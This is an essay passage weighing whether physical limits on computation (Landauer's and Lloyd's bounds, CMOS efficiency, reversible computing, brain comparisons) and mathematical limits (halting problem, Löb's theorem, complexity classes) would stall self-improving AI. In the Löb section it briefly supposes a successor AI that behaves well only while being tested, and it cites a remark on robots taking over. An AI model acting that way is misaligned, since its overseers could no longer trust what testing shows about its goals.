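Lloyd applied such limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*², which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Bekenstein's bound would allow a sphere of that mass and volume about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, but Lloyd calculated from thermodynamics that the computer could store only about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

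Lloyd's computer is unlikely to be built. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to correct its errors and shed the resulting heat through its surface. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

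Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is lower, at about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. It assumes that each atomic nucleus stores one bit and that electromagnetic forces change each bit 10¹⁵ times a second. Getting data in and out would still be a problem, because reading 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits a second would take about three thousand years.

The speed of light limits how many processors can work together on one calculation. In one tick of an H100's clock, light travels about 16 centimetres, and signals in wires are slower. Markov cites a resulting limit that Fisher derived in 1988. In *t* ticks, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to *t*. In three dimensions their number grows with *t*³, and each can do at most *t* steps, so together they do at most about *t*⁴. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation of 10²⁴ steps therefore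 takes at least 10⁶ ticks. On a flat chip the total grows only with *t*³, so the same calculation takes at least 10⁸ ticks.

Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits. It restricts how soon a single calculation can finish, but not how many can run at once. Heat also makes it hard to build in three dimensions. Doubling the width of a cube of processors gives it eight times as many processors but only four times the surface to cool them through.

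Lloyd's limits are far too loose to support the sceptic's case. Nvidia's Rubin chip performs up to 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Reaching Lloyd's maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ would take about 114 doublings, or 230 years at one doubling every two years. Counting the many single-bit steps in each arithmetic operation would lower these figures somewhat, but nobody's forecast of a singularity depends on the difference.

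### The limits of silicon chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), which builds logic circuits from pairs of silicon transistors. Some limits are specific to CMOS, and a machine built with another technology could in principle get past them. Manufacturers have also got past apparent limits without changing technology. Markov describes a rule of optics by which the lasers that print chips, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, should not produce details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used these lasers to print the 45-nanometre to 14-nanometre generations. The rule held, but it assumed that the stencil has the same shape as the printed pattern, and engineers distorted the stencils so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

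Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much improvement CMOS has left. They added up the smallest plausible energy for the two main costs of an operation on 4-bit numbers:

- **Switching transistors.** Holding a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times the energy of Landauer's limit or more, and CMOS turns nearly all of it into heat at each switch. They allowed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so they assumed at least 30 switches per operation and at most 3,000.
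- **Charging wires.** The energy is the wire's capacitance per metre, times its length, times the number of wires, times the square of the voltage. They allowed for capacitance to fall to a tenth of its present value, and for the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts to as little as 0.1.

They drew random values from these ranges many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Adjusted for numerical precision, this is about 207 times as efficient as an H100, or 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so a 40-fold or a 1,000-fold improvement would not be surprising. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach the central estimate in the early 2040s.

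The estimate is generous to CMOS because it counts the wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the longer trips to memory. By the figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 65,000 times as much energy as adding them. A chip that fetches data often would therefore stop improving well below this ceiling, as Dettmers's argument about moving data suggests. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues excluded light signals, analogue circuits, carbon nanotubes, computing inside the memory, and chips that recover their energy.

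### How far a current chip is from Landauer's limit

Nvidia's Rubin chip shows how much the estimated distance to the physical limits depends on assumptions. Nvidia specifies 40,000 of these chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. The chip's peak speed is 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

- Energy per operation: 2,500 watts ÷ (1.75 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules.
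- Landauer's minimum, if an operation erases ten bits: 10 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.
- Ratio: about 5 million, or 22 doublings.

The figure of ten bit erasures per operation comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note by Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. An operation takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases eight bits, and Forethought adds about two more for intermediate steps.

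The choice of chip hardly affects the distance. Lenovo Press lists Nvidia's previous chip, the B200, at 1,000 watts and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, which puts it 23 doublings from the same minimum. The number of erasures has a much larger effect, since each tenfold increase removes 3.3 doublings. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many transistors as a 4-bit one, so about 120 transistors would switch in each operation. The distance shrinks if every switch erases a bit, or uses a hundred times the minimum energy to be reliable.

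| Assumed minimum for one 8-bit operation | Cost in bit erasures | Possible gain over Rubin | Doublings | Years, at 2.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lost input and a little more | 10 | 5,000,000 | 22 | 60 |
| One erasure for each transistor that switches | 120 | 400,000 | 19 | 50 |
| A hundred times as much for each switch | 12,000 | 4,000 | 12 | 32 |
| Central CMOS estimate of Ho and colleagues | about 300,000 | 170 | 7 | 20 |

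These figures use peak speed. If a chip achieves only 40 per cent of its peak while drawing full power, each useful operation takes two and a half times as much energy, which adds 1.3 doublings to every row.

Two people can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether chips are close to the limit or millions of times away from it. The last row applies if engineers keep building roughly what they build now, and the first applies if they find a near-perfect machine of a kind nobody has designed, though one that still erases information as ordinary computers do.

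### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for a computer that never erases anything. Landauer considered such a machine but gave up on the idea because it would have to record every step and would soon run out of memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the record. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its blank starting state without erasing it. This approach is called reversible computing.

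The method uses a lot of memory or a lot of time. A computer that cannot store every intermediate step has to save a few checkpoints and recompute what lies between them. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) explain in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* that a machine with room for *S* checkpoints can complete a calculation of at most 2^(*S* − 1) segments without erasing anything. With Bennett's method, each extra checkpoint doubles the possible length and triples the number of moves. Eleven checkpoints are enough for 1,024 segments, but the machine makes 59,049 moves, or about 58 per segment.

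Those extra moves also take energy, because every real device loses some when it runs at a useful speed. Thumann and Soloveichik therefore looked for the mixture of reversing and erasing that uses the least energy. Suppose a machine has room for four checkpoints, and erasing one takes as much energy as eight reversible moves. In a long calculation, the machine uses the least energy if it advances four segments with nine reversible moves, erases one checkpoint and repeats. Every four segments then take the energy of 17 moves, compared with 36 if the machine erased after every segment. But if erasing takes less energy than a reversible move, the machine should erase everything, and reversibility saves nothing.

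Reversible chips also have to run slowly, because a wire heats up more when its voltage changes quickly. They raise and lower their voltages gradually, a technique known as adiabatic switching. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that running the clock at half speed cuts the power to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed for half the power.

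This trade is worthwhile only if chips are cheap. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. By Earley's rule, a buyer who replaced it with ten equally expensive chips running at a tenth of the speed would save $2,700 on electricity but spend another $270,000 on chips. The trade would make more sense where electricity or cooling was in short supply, or if machines could make chips very cheaply.

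Reversible computing could save energy long before chips come near Landauer's limit, because a reversible circuit can recover part of the electrical charge that represents a bit, whereas an ordinary circuit discards all of that charge when it discards the bit. CMOS uses about a million times the limit each time it switches, according to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing reversible circuits. In August 2025, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving is less than one doubling of energy efficiency. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the technique is slow and will take a long time to become mainstream.

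Markov was more doubtful, because conventional chips lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them. Carrying a bit along a wire is already logically reversible and still wastes energy, so reversible logic alone would not help. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, the physicist Daniel Loss (2026) proposes storing bits in electron spins. He calculates that each logic operation would use about a hundred times Landauer's limit at 4 kelvins, and might use less than the limit with a better device. Neither estimate includes the energy for refrigeration. Nobody has yet built a computer from this design.

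### The brain as a working example

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human intelligence at that power. The brain is better evidence of what physics allows than any calculation about hypothetical machines.

The brain's computing speed is harder to estimate. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Rubin's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 17 times that rate, and the chip uses 125 times as much power as the brain. On these figures, the brain uses about a seventh as much energy per operation as Rubin, but a CMOS chip at Ho and colleagues' ceiling would be more than 20 times as energy-efficient as the brain.

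Estimates of how close brains come to Landauer's limit differ by seven orders of magnitude. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) estimates that the human brain performs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second using only 1.26 times the limit. If they are right, no machine that erases information could do the brain's work on much less power. But they extrapolated to 86 billion neurons from a theory of small spherical clusters, and their simulations included networks of just 3,600 and 15,600 neurons. *Brain activity and cognition* reports a measurement of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each bit of visual information in a blowfly, 17 million times Landauer's limit. The two results concern different animals, and the second covers only vision, but so large a gap still suggests that such estimates are imprecise.

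The comparison with the brain also omits the work of producing the software. Carlsmith explains in his full report for Open Philanthropy that his figure covers only enough computing power to perform the tasks, not the training or engineering that would create such a system. A computer can have enough computing power to match a brain and still lack a program that does so.

This omission caused an argument in the thread *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*. When a commenter pointed out how little energy a brilliant person's brain has used by the age of 20, the sceptic who started the thread replied that evolution had already done much of the work, over millions of years, in producing the 700 megabytes of human DNA. The commenter answered that writing 700 megabytes into a memory takes very little energy, about 16 picojoules at Landauer's limit. The commenter is right about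 the physical limit, but that figure excludes the energy needed to find out which 700 megabytes to write, which may be most of the total.

### Forethought's estimates of the room left

In a note, Forethought tries to measure the whole distance, including software. It uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, and deliberately leaves out regulation, cost and other human obstacles.

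| Source of improvement | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology within CMOS | about 2 |
| Chip technology up to Landauer's limit, including CMOS | about 6 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | about 14 |

For software, Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which is about what Carlsmith's figure gives over 30 years. It assumes that training an AI system at the level of the best people would at first take 10²⁹ operations, a hundred thousand times as many, so matching human efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. It adds four to ten more for improvements on the brain, because people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution had to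 work with biological parts. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives about 13 in its summary and about 12 "with large uncertainty" in its body.

The estimate of two orders of magnitude within CMOS comes from Ho and colleagues, and the estimate of six up to Landauer's limit assumes ten erasures per operation. The production estimate is based on energy. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that share might grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth might then increase the total energy supply another 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. The 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, which physics permits but the public would be unlikely to accept.

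The software estimate is the second largest, after the one that uses all the Sun's energy, and the most speculative. The chip estimates compare a measured machine with a limit set by a known physical law. The software estimate relies on an uncertain figure for the brain, an assumed training run and a guess about how far a learner could surpass the brain. If the first human-level system needed only 10²⁷ operations to train, the same method would give 10 orders of magnitude instead of 12. No known theorem gives the minimum training needed for general intelligence, as one does for the number of comparisons needed to sort a list.

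Davidson and colleagues compare these numbers with past AI progress. They count three orders of magnitude of effective compute as one jump of the size that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, or GPT-3 from GPT-4. Twelve orders of magnitude would then be four such jumps from software alone. This is the same estimate as a trillionfold improvement, though it sounds much less extravagant. The comparison assumes that ability will keep rising with effective compute as it has so far.

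### Sceptics who think the room is small

Jacob Cannell has probably given the most detailed defence of the view that little room for improvement is left. His *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is already near the practical limits of energy efficiency. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell counts the energy needed to store bits reliably, the noise in the brain's analogue signals and the losses in its wiring. He estimates that the equivalent of multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is close to the ceiling for CMOS that Ho and colleagues reached by a different method.

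The reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that thermodynamics requires none of these energy losses. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit, and a digital multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which erase information and waste the energy in their wires, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He expects progress to be rapid but fairly smooth, and was arguing against the idea that a machine running on ordinary chips could rewrite its own code and become vastly more efficient within days.

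With that qualification, Cannell's argument about hardware is reasonable, since rewriting a program cannot change how much energy a transistor uses. Rewriting can reduce the number of operations the program needs, however, and Cannell admits that his case for the brain's software being near a limit is "softer and less quantitative".

Machines can also surpass the brain by using more power, even if they are no more efficient. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a computer that matched the brain but used 10,000 times as much energy would need $20 of electricity an hour. That is more than most minimum wages, although a commenter on the singularity thread claimed that such a computer would cost less than the minimum wage in many countries. At a thousand times the brain's consumption, the electricity would cost $2 an hour. Cannell thinks energy matters little here because human workers cost tens of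 thousands of times as much as the energy they use. When critics suggested making more chips, he replied that Nvidia did not yet make a million top-end GPUs a year and would need time to expand. The expansion did take time, but by early 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s.

The sceptic in that thread based the case on a limit of 10²² operations per euro. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, with which a chip at Ho and colleagues' ceiling would perform about 10²² operations on 16-bit numbers. The proposed limit is therefore a fair estimate for CMOS, but physics would allow at least tens of thousands of times as many operations. The limit is also not very restrictive, since the electricity for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $10,000 at that price.

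The same sceptic's better argument was that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than a person can exist. Evolution produced people with IQs of up to about 200, and perhaps intelligence levels off at 210. Others replied that human brains evolved under constraints that had little to do with intelligence, so they are unlikely to be near the maximum. That seems right, but it relies on evolution rather than physics. Physical limits on energy and information can't settle the question, because they restrict how many operations a machine can perform, not how much intelligence it can get from them.

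## Mathematical limits on what self-improving machines can do

Premise 4 claims that limits would stall self-improving machines after a few generations. Mathematical limits are an appealing basis for this claim because they apply to any machine, regardless of its energy supply or materials. Some are theorems, which no future discovery can overturn. Others are conjectures that computer scientists relied on because decades of work had failed to refute them. In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the most widely used of these conjectures.

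A proved limit holds only under the conditions its proof assumes. To stall self-improvement, the limit would have to apply to a machine that only has to outperform its predecessor on the problems it actually encounters.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A self-improving machine has to judge whether a rewritten version of itself works. The best-known limit on such judgements is the halting problem: given a program and its input, will the program ever finish? Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can get this right in every case. Suppose one could, and call it H. A programmer could then use H to write a contrary program, D, that takes the text of any program and does the following:

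- D runs H to find out whether that program would finish if its input were its own text.
- If H's output is yes, D goes round in a loop for ever.
- If H's output is no, D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it never finishes if H outputs yes and finishes at once if H outputs no. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice published a much broader result. No general procedure can decide a question about what programs compute if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Suppose a test could recognise every program that adds numbers correctly. To find out whether some program P ever finishes, one could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then adds correctly. The new program adds correctly only if P finishes, so the test would solve the halting problem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*,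 prove a similar result for self-improvement: no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program improves it.

These limits rule out a perfect test for every program, but a self-improving machine does not need one. It can use a test with the outcomes "works", "fails" and "unknown", and discard every rewrite marked "unknown". It will lose some good rewrites, which slows its progress but need not stop it. It can also check for properties that are easier to test. For example, running a program for an hour shows whether it finishes within an hour, even though no general method can determine whether every program eventually finishes. The machine can also write its successor in a style that makes proofs easy, as careful programmers already do.

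Proving properties of particular programs is getting much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the proofs did not require a method that works on all possible libraries. But a property has to be stated precisely before a machine can prove it, and "better at research" is harder to state than a security property.

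Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, implies that a programmer can write a program that obtains a complete copy of its own text and performs any computation on it. This disproves one version of the related worry that no system can fully understand itself. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code. They suspect that fully autonomous self-improvement requires this ability, and they find no evidence that current language models fully have it. Human engineers have improved AI for decades without being able to simulate their own brains, so a machine could presumably make some progress without it too.

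### Problems that need more time

Some problems have answers that a computer can always find, but only slowly. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that a computer with substantially more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. The proof reuses the trick behind D. One example is the problem of working out what a program of length *n* outputs within *n*³ steps when given its own text, then giving the opposite answer. A computer can solve this by running the program for *n*³ steps, with a little overhead, but no program can solve it in *n*² steps, because given its own text it would have to output the opposite of what it outputs.

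Similar reasoning shows that some problems need exponential time. One is deciding which player can force a win from a given chess position on an *n* by *n* board. As *n* grows, every method of perfect play becomes impractically slow, however intelligent the machine. But real chess has only 64 squares, and programs beat every human player without having solved it. So the result does not prevent a machine from building a successor that plays better but still makes mistakes.

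The theorem also gives some support to the case for a singularity. It guarantees that extra time always lets a machine solve problems it could not solve before, so in this sense more computing power never stops being useful, although those problems may not be ones anyone cares about.

### No free lunch

A machine that improves all its abilities presumably becomes better at learning, which the "no free lunch" theorems seem to rule out. David Wolpert published one about learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, another about search in 1997. The theorems show that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

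A program sees the first four digits of a five-digit sequence of zeros and ones and has to predict the fifth. Two of the 32 possible sequences begin with 0101, namely 01010 and 01011. A program that continues the pattern gets the first one right, and a program that breaks it gets the second one right. Each of the 16 possible beginnings has two possible endings in the same way, so every program, including one that tosses a coin, is right half the time on average across all 32 sequences.

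The theorem's average gives every sequence equal weight, and nearly all long sequences have no pattern. There are 2^*n* sequences of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(*n* − 10) descriptions shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Real data do have patterns. A photograph, for example, can be compressed to a fraction of its size because neighbouring points usually have similar colours. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a machine from outperforming its predecessor on real data, just as it doesn't prevent a meteorologist from predicting the weather better than a coin toss would.

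The theorem does rule out a learner that assumes nothing about the world. Any machine that gets better at problems with patterns must get worse at some others, but nearly all of those have no pattern, and nobody will ever ask the machine to solve them.

### What a closed program can gain

The algorithmic information of some data, *K*, measures how much information they contain as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs them. A million zeros contain very little, and so do the first million digits of π, because short programs produce both. A million random digits contain about 3.3 million bits.

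Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, used this measure to derive a limit on self-improvement. Suppose a program P uses no outside data, makes no random choices, and has written a successor S by the end of *n* steps. Anyone can reproduce S from the text of P, the number *n*, and an instruction to run P for *n* steps and copy out the successor. The instruction has a fixed length *c*, and writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* bits. Apart from a few bits to mark where the number ends, this gives:

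*K*(S) ≤ *K*(P) + log₂ *n* + *c*

The gain is tiny. After 10²⁶ steps, the number of operations in a large training run, log₂ *n* is about 86 bits, or eleven characters of text. A computer that had run at Lloyd's maximum speed since the universe began would reach about 227 bits. Splitting the work into generations makes no difference, because a chain of programs that each write the next is still one long computation.

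The bound is correct, but it doesn't measure ability, because *K* ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. A very short program could list all possible proofs in order of length and stop when it reached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By Mahoney's measure, such a proof therefore adds almost nothing to the axioms of mathematics. Yet mathematicians had looked for one since 1859. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician unveiled one in November, found with Claude's help.

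Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth, which is roughly the time it takes to compute some data from their shortest descriptions. A program that receives no outside input can add a great deal of depth while adding hardly any information. In 2017, for example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It used random numbers, but a short program could have generated adequate substitutes.

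The bound also stops applying once data come in from outside, and an ordinary internet connection delivers 86 bits in well under a thousandth of a second. It still matters for facts that do not follow from what the machine already knows, such as whether a drug is safe, because a machine cut off from outside data could not work those out in any number of generations. This is a reason to expect experiments to limit how fast some fields advance, but not to expect progress to halt after three or four rounds.

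### Proofs about a successor

A machine that designs a successor might want proof that the successor will pursue the same goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this in 2013. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof. Let T be a formal system that can handle arithmetic, and let □S stand for "T proves S". Löb's theorem is:

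If T proves that □S → S, then T proves S.

A machine that reasons in a formal system T could justify relying on T's proofs by proving □S → S for every statement S, where □S means "T proves S". But by Löb's theorem, T proves □S → S only if it also proves S, so T would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system that includes basic arithmetic therefore can't prove that it is reliable in this sense.

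Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove in T that the action serves its goal, and it is designing a successor that will follow the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a more intelligent successor is meant to think of things its designer can't. It needs a general argument that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action serves the goal, and that whatever T proves is true, so the action will serve the goal. But the machine can't prove in T that whatever T proves is true.

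The machine can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ contain the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let each of T₁, T₂ and so on add an axiom stating that the previous system is reliable. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on down to T₀. The series has no system weaker than T₀, so the chain ends after ten generations. This result comes closer than any other theorem to the stall described in premise 4.

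Logicians have found several ways around the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested a system that treats the number of remaining generations as an unknown, κ. Each machine proves that its successor is safe for κ − 1 further steps. The proofs leave κ unspecified, so all the machines can use the same axioms. Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless series of systems in which each proves the next consistent. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A program that uses it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable without proving that they are right. These results are more mathematical demonstrations than designs, and logical induction is far too slow to use on anything large.

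A more practical reply is that the machine can test its successor. The self-improving systems that Zhang and colleagues review use such tests to select what to keep. If the successor passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, that gives about 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand such tests. Mathematicians similarly work with axioms whose consistency they can't prove from those axioms alone.

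Testing reveals little about situations unlike the tests, and a successor with different goals might behave well only while it is being tested. Löb's theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that each generation will keep the goals of the last. It gives little support to sceptics of a singularity, because it would stall only a machine that won't build anything without proof.

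### Walsh's argument from hard problems

Other possible limits concern problems that computers can solve in principle but perhaps never quickly. Complexity theory studies how efficiently computers can solve problems, and Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this efficiency matters to philosophers as well as engineers.

Its most famous question concerns two classes of problem, P and NP. P contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose Facebook's owner wants to find 300 users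 who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a program has to look up 44,850 pairs, which takes a moment. But three billion users can form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

The standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition mentions three variables, as in "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices of true and false values. Any problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, so a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

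In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) uses this theory to argue against the singularity. He argues that exponential growth in a machine's performance cannot overcome computational complexity. If a method takes 2^*n* steps for *n* variables, making the machine a billion times faster lets it handle only 30 more variables in the same time. If a method takes *n*! steps (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *n*) for *n* items, a machine that could handle 20 items can handle 26 after the same speed-up.

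He also acknowledges the objection that complexity theory is mostly about the worst case, while AI relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. But he thinks there are fundamental limits on the quality of heuristics too, so some kinds of problem would be too hard for even a superhuman intelligence to solve approximately.

A theorem from October 2026 supports him on this. Aaronson reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results it published on the same day. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better approximation than known methods do, unless P equals NP. One such problem is splitting a class into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. A random split separates half the pairs on average, and a method from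 1995 guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible class, so a method could still do better on a particular one.

The writer Ramez Naam applied the argument from complexity to the design of intelligence. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team with an intelligence of 1 does four units of work to build a machine with an intelligence of 2. The machine works twice as fast, so in the same time it does eight units and builds a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83. The next two machines reach 3.36 and 3.67, and no later machine passes 4.

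Naam's own figures were more pessimistic. He wrote that the second machine would be only 70 per cent as intelligent as the first, but that figure assumes the first machine has only a quarter of the time that the human team had. His argument still works without this error, as long as the square law holds and nobody gives the later machines more time or better hardware. However, the square law is an assumption that no theorem establishes.

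### Branwen's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen disputes an argument made by Naam and others, and thinks every step of it is doubtful or false. As Branwen lays it out, the argument is that the problems that matter are in hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can. Solving slightly larger problems would bring only slightly greater rewards, which would have only small long-term consequences.

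The most important objection is that real tasks seldom require an exact answer in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have found the shortest tour for a case of that size. For a list of 1,904,711 cities around the world, they had by 2007 found a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. Closing that gap could take an enormous amount of further computing and would make no practical difference to a delivery company. SAT solvers also take exponential time in the worst case, but they routinely handle large formulas that arise in practice.

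People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't need human vision. Two machines that face the same exponential growth can differ greatly in speed, because complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, which better code and special chips can improve by several orders of magnitude. Naam's calculation holds resources fixed, but an intelligent machine might acquire more. With a million times as much computing power, it could handle only about 20 more variables in a problem that takes 2^*n* steps, but it could solve a problem a thousand times larger if the problem takes *n*² steps.

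Small advantages can add up, too. If two gamblers start with 100 chips each and bet one chip a round until one of them is broke, a player who wins 51 per cent of the rounds will take all the chips about 98 per cent of the time. Branwen also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could take over without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly, since they would only need better heuristics than people have.

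Cryptography is a harder case for Branwen. Cryptographers look for problems that are difficult in nearly every instance, so the difference between typical and worst cases doesn't help an attacker much. He answers that attackers seldom have to solve the mathematical problem. The US National Security Agency, for example, has intercepted computers in the post, planted flaws in security software and stolen keys. This is a good answer about spying, but in giving it he concedes that some mathematical problems would be too hard even for a superhuman machine.

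Nobody knows for certain whether designing a better AI is more like cryptography or planning a delivery route. Evidence from neural networks suggests it is more like planning a route. Finding the best possible weights for a network is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any problem in NP, but backpropagation routinely finds weights that are good enough to be useful. Developers have never needed the best weights, and if they had, the difficulty of finding them would already have stopped machine learning.

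### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P does not equal NP, 3-SAT might not take exponential time. With *n* variables it could take 2^√*n* steps, for instance, which grows faster than any polynomial but for 10,000 variables is only 2¹⁰⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^*cn* steps. This Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) would rule out a method that takes 2^√*n* steps. A strong version, SETH, implies that as the number of variables in each condition grows, no method does much better than trying every choice.

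Researchers used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were also hard. For example, if SETH was true, nobody could compare two long strings of text or DNA, letter by letter, in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. ETH was unproven, but Beame told students in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024) that it seemed a reasonable conjecture, since fifty years of work on 3-SAT had barely improved on brute force. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely sure of SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

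AI models refuted both in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of Claude found the central method on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For formulas with *n* variables and *m* conditions, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as

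(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The O stands for constant factors omitted from the formula. ETH fails because log log *n* grows more slowly than √log *n*, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*. The decline is slow, though. With base-2 logarithms and the constants ignored, the exponent is about 0.97*n* for a million variables and still about 0.49*n* for 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

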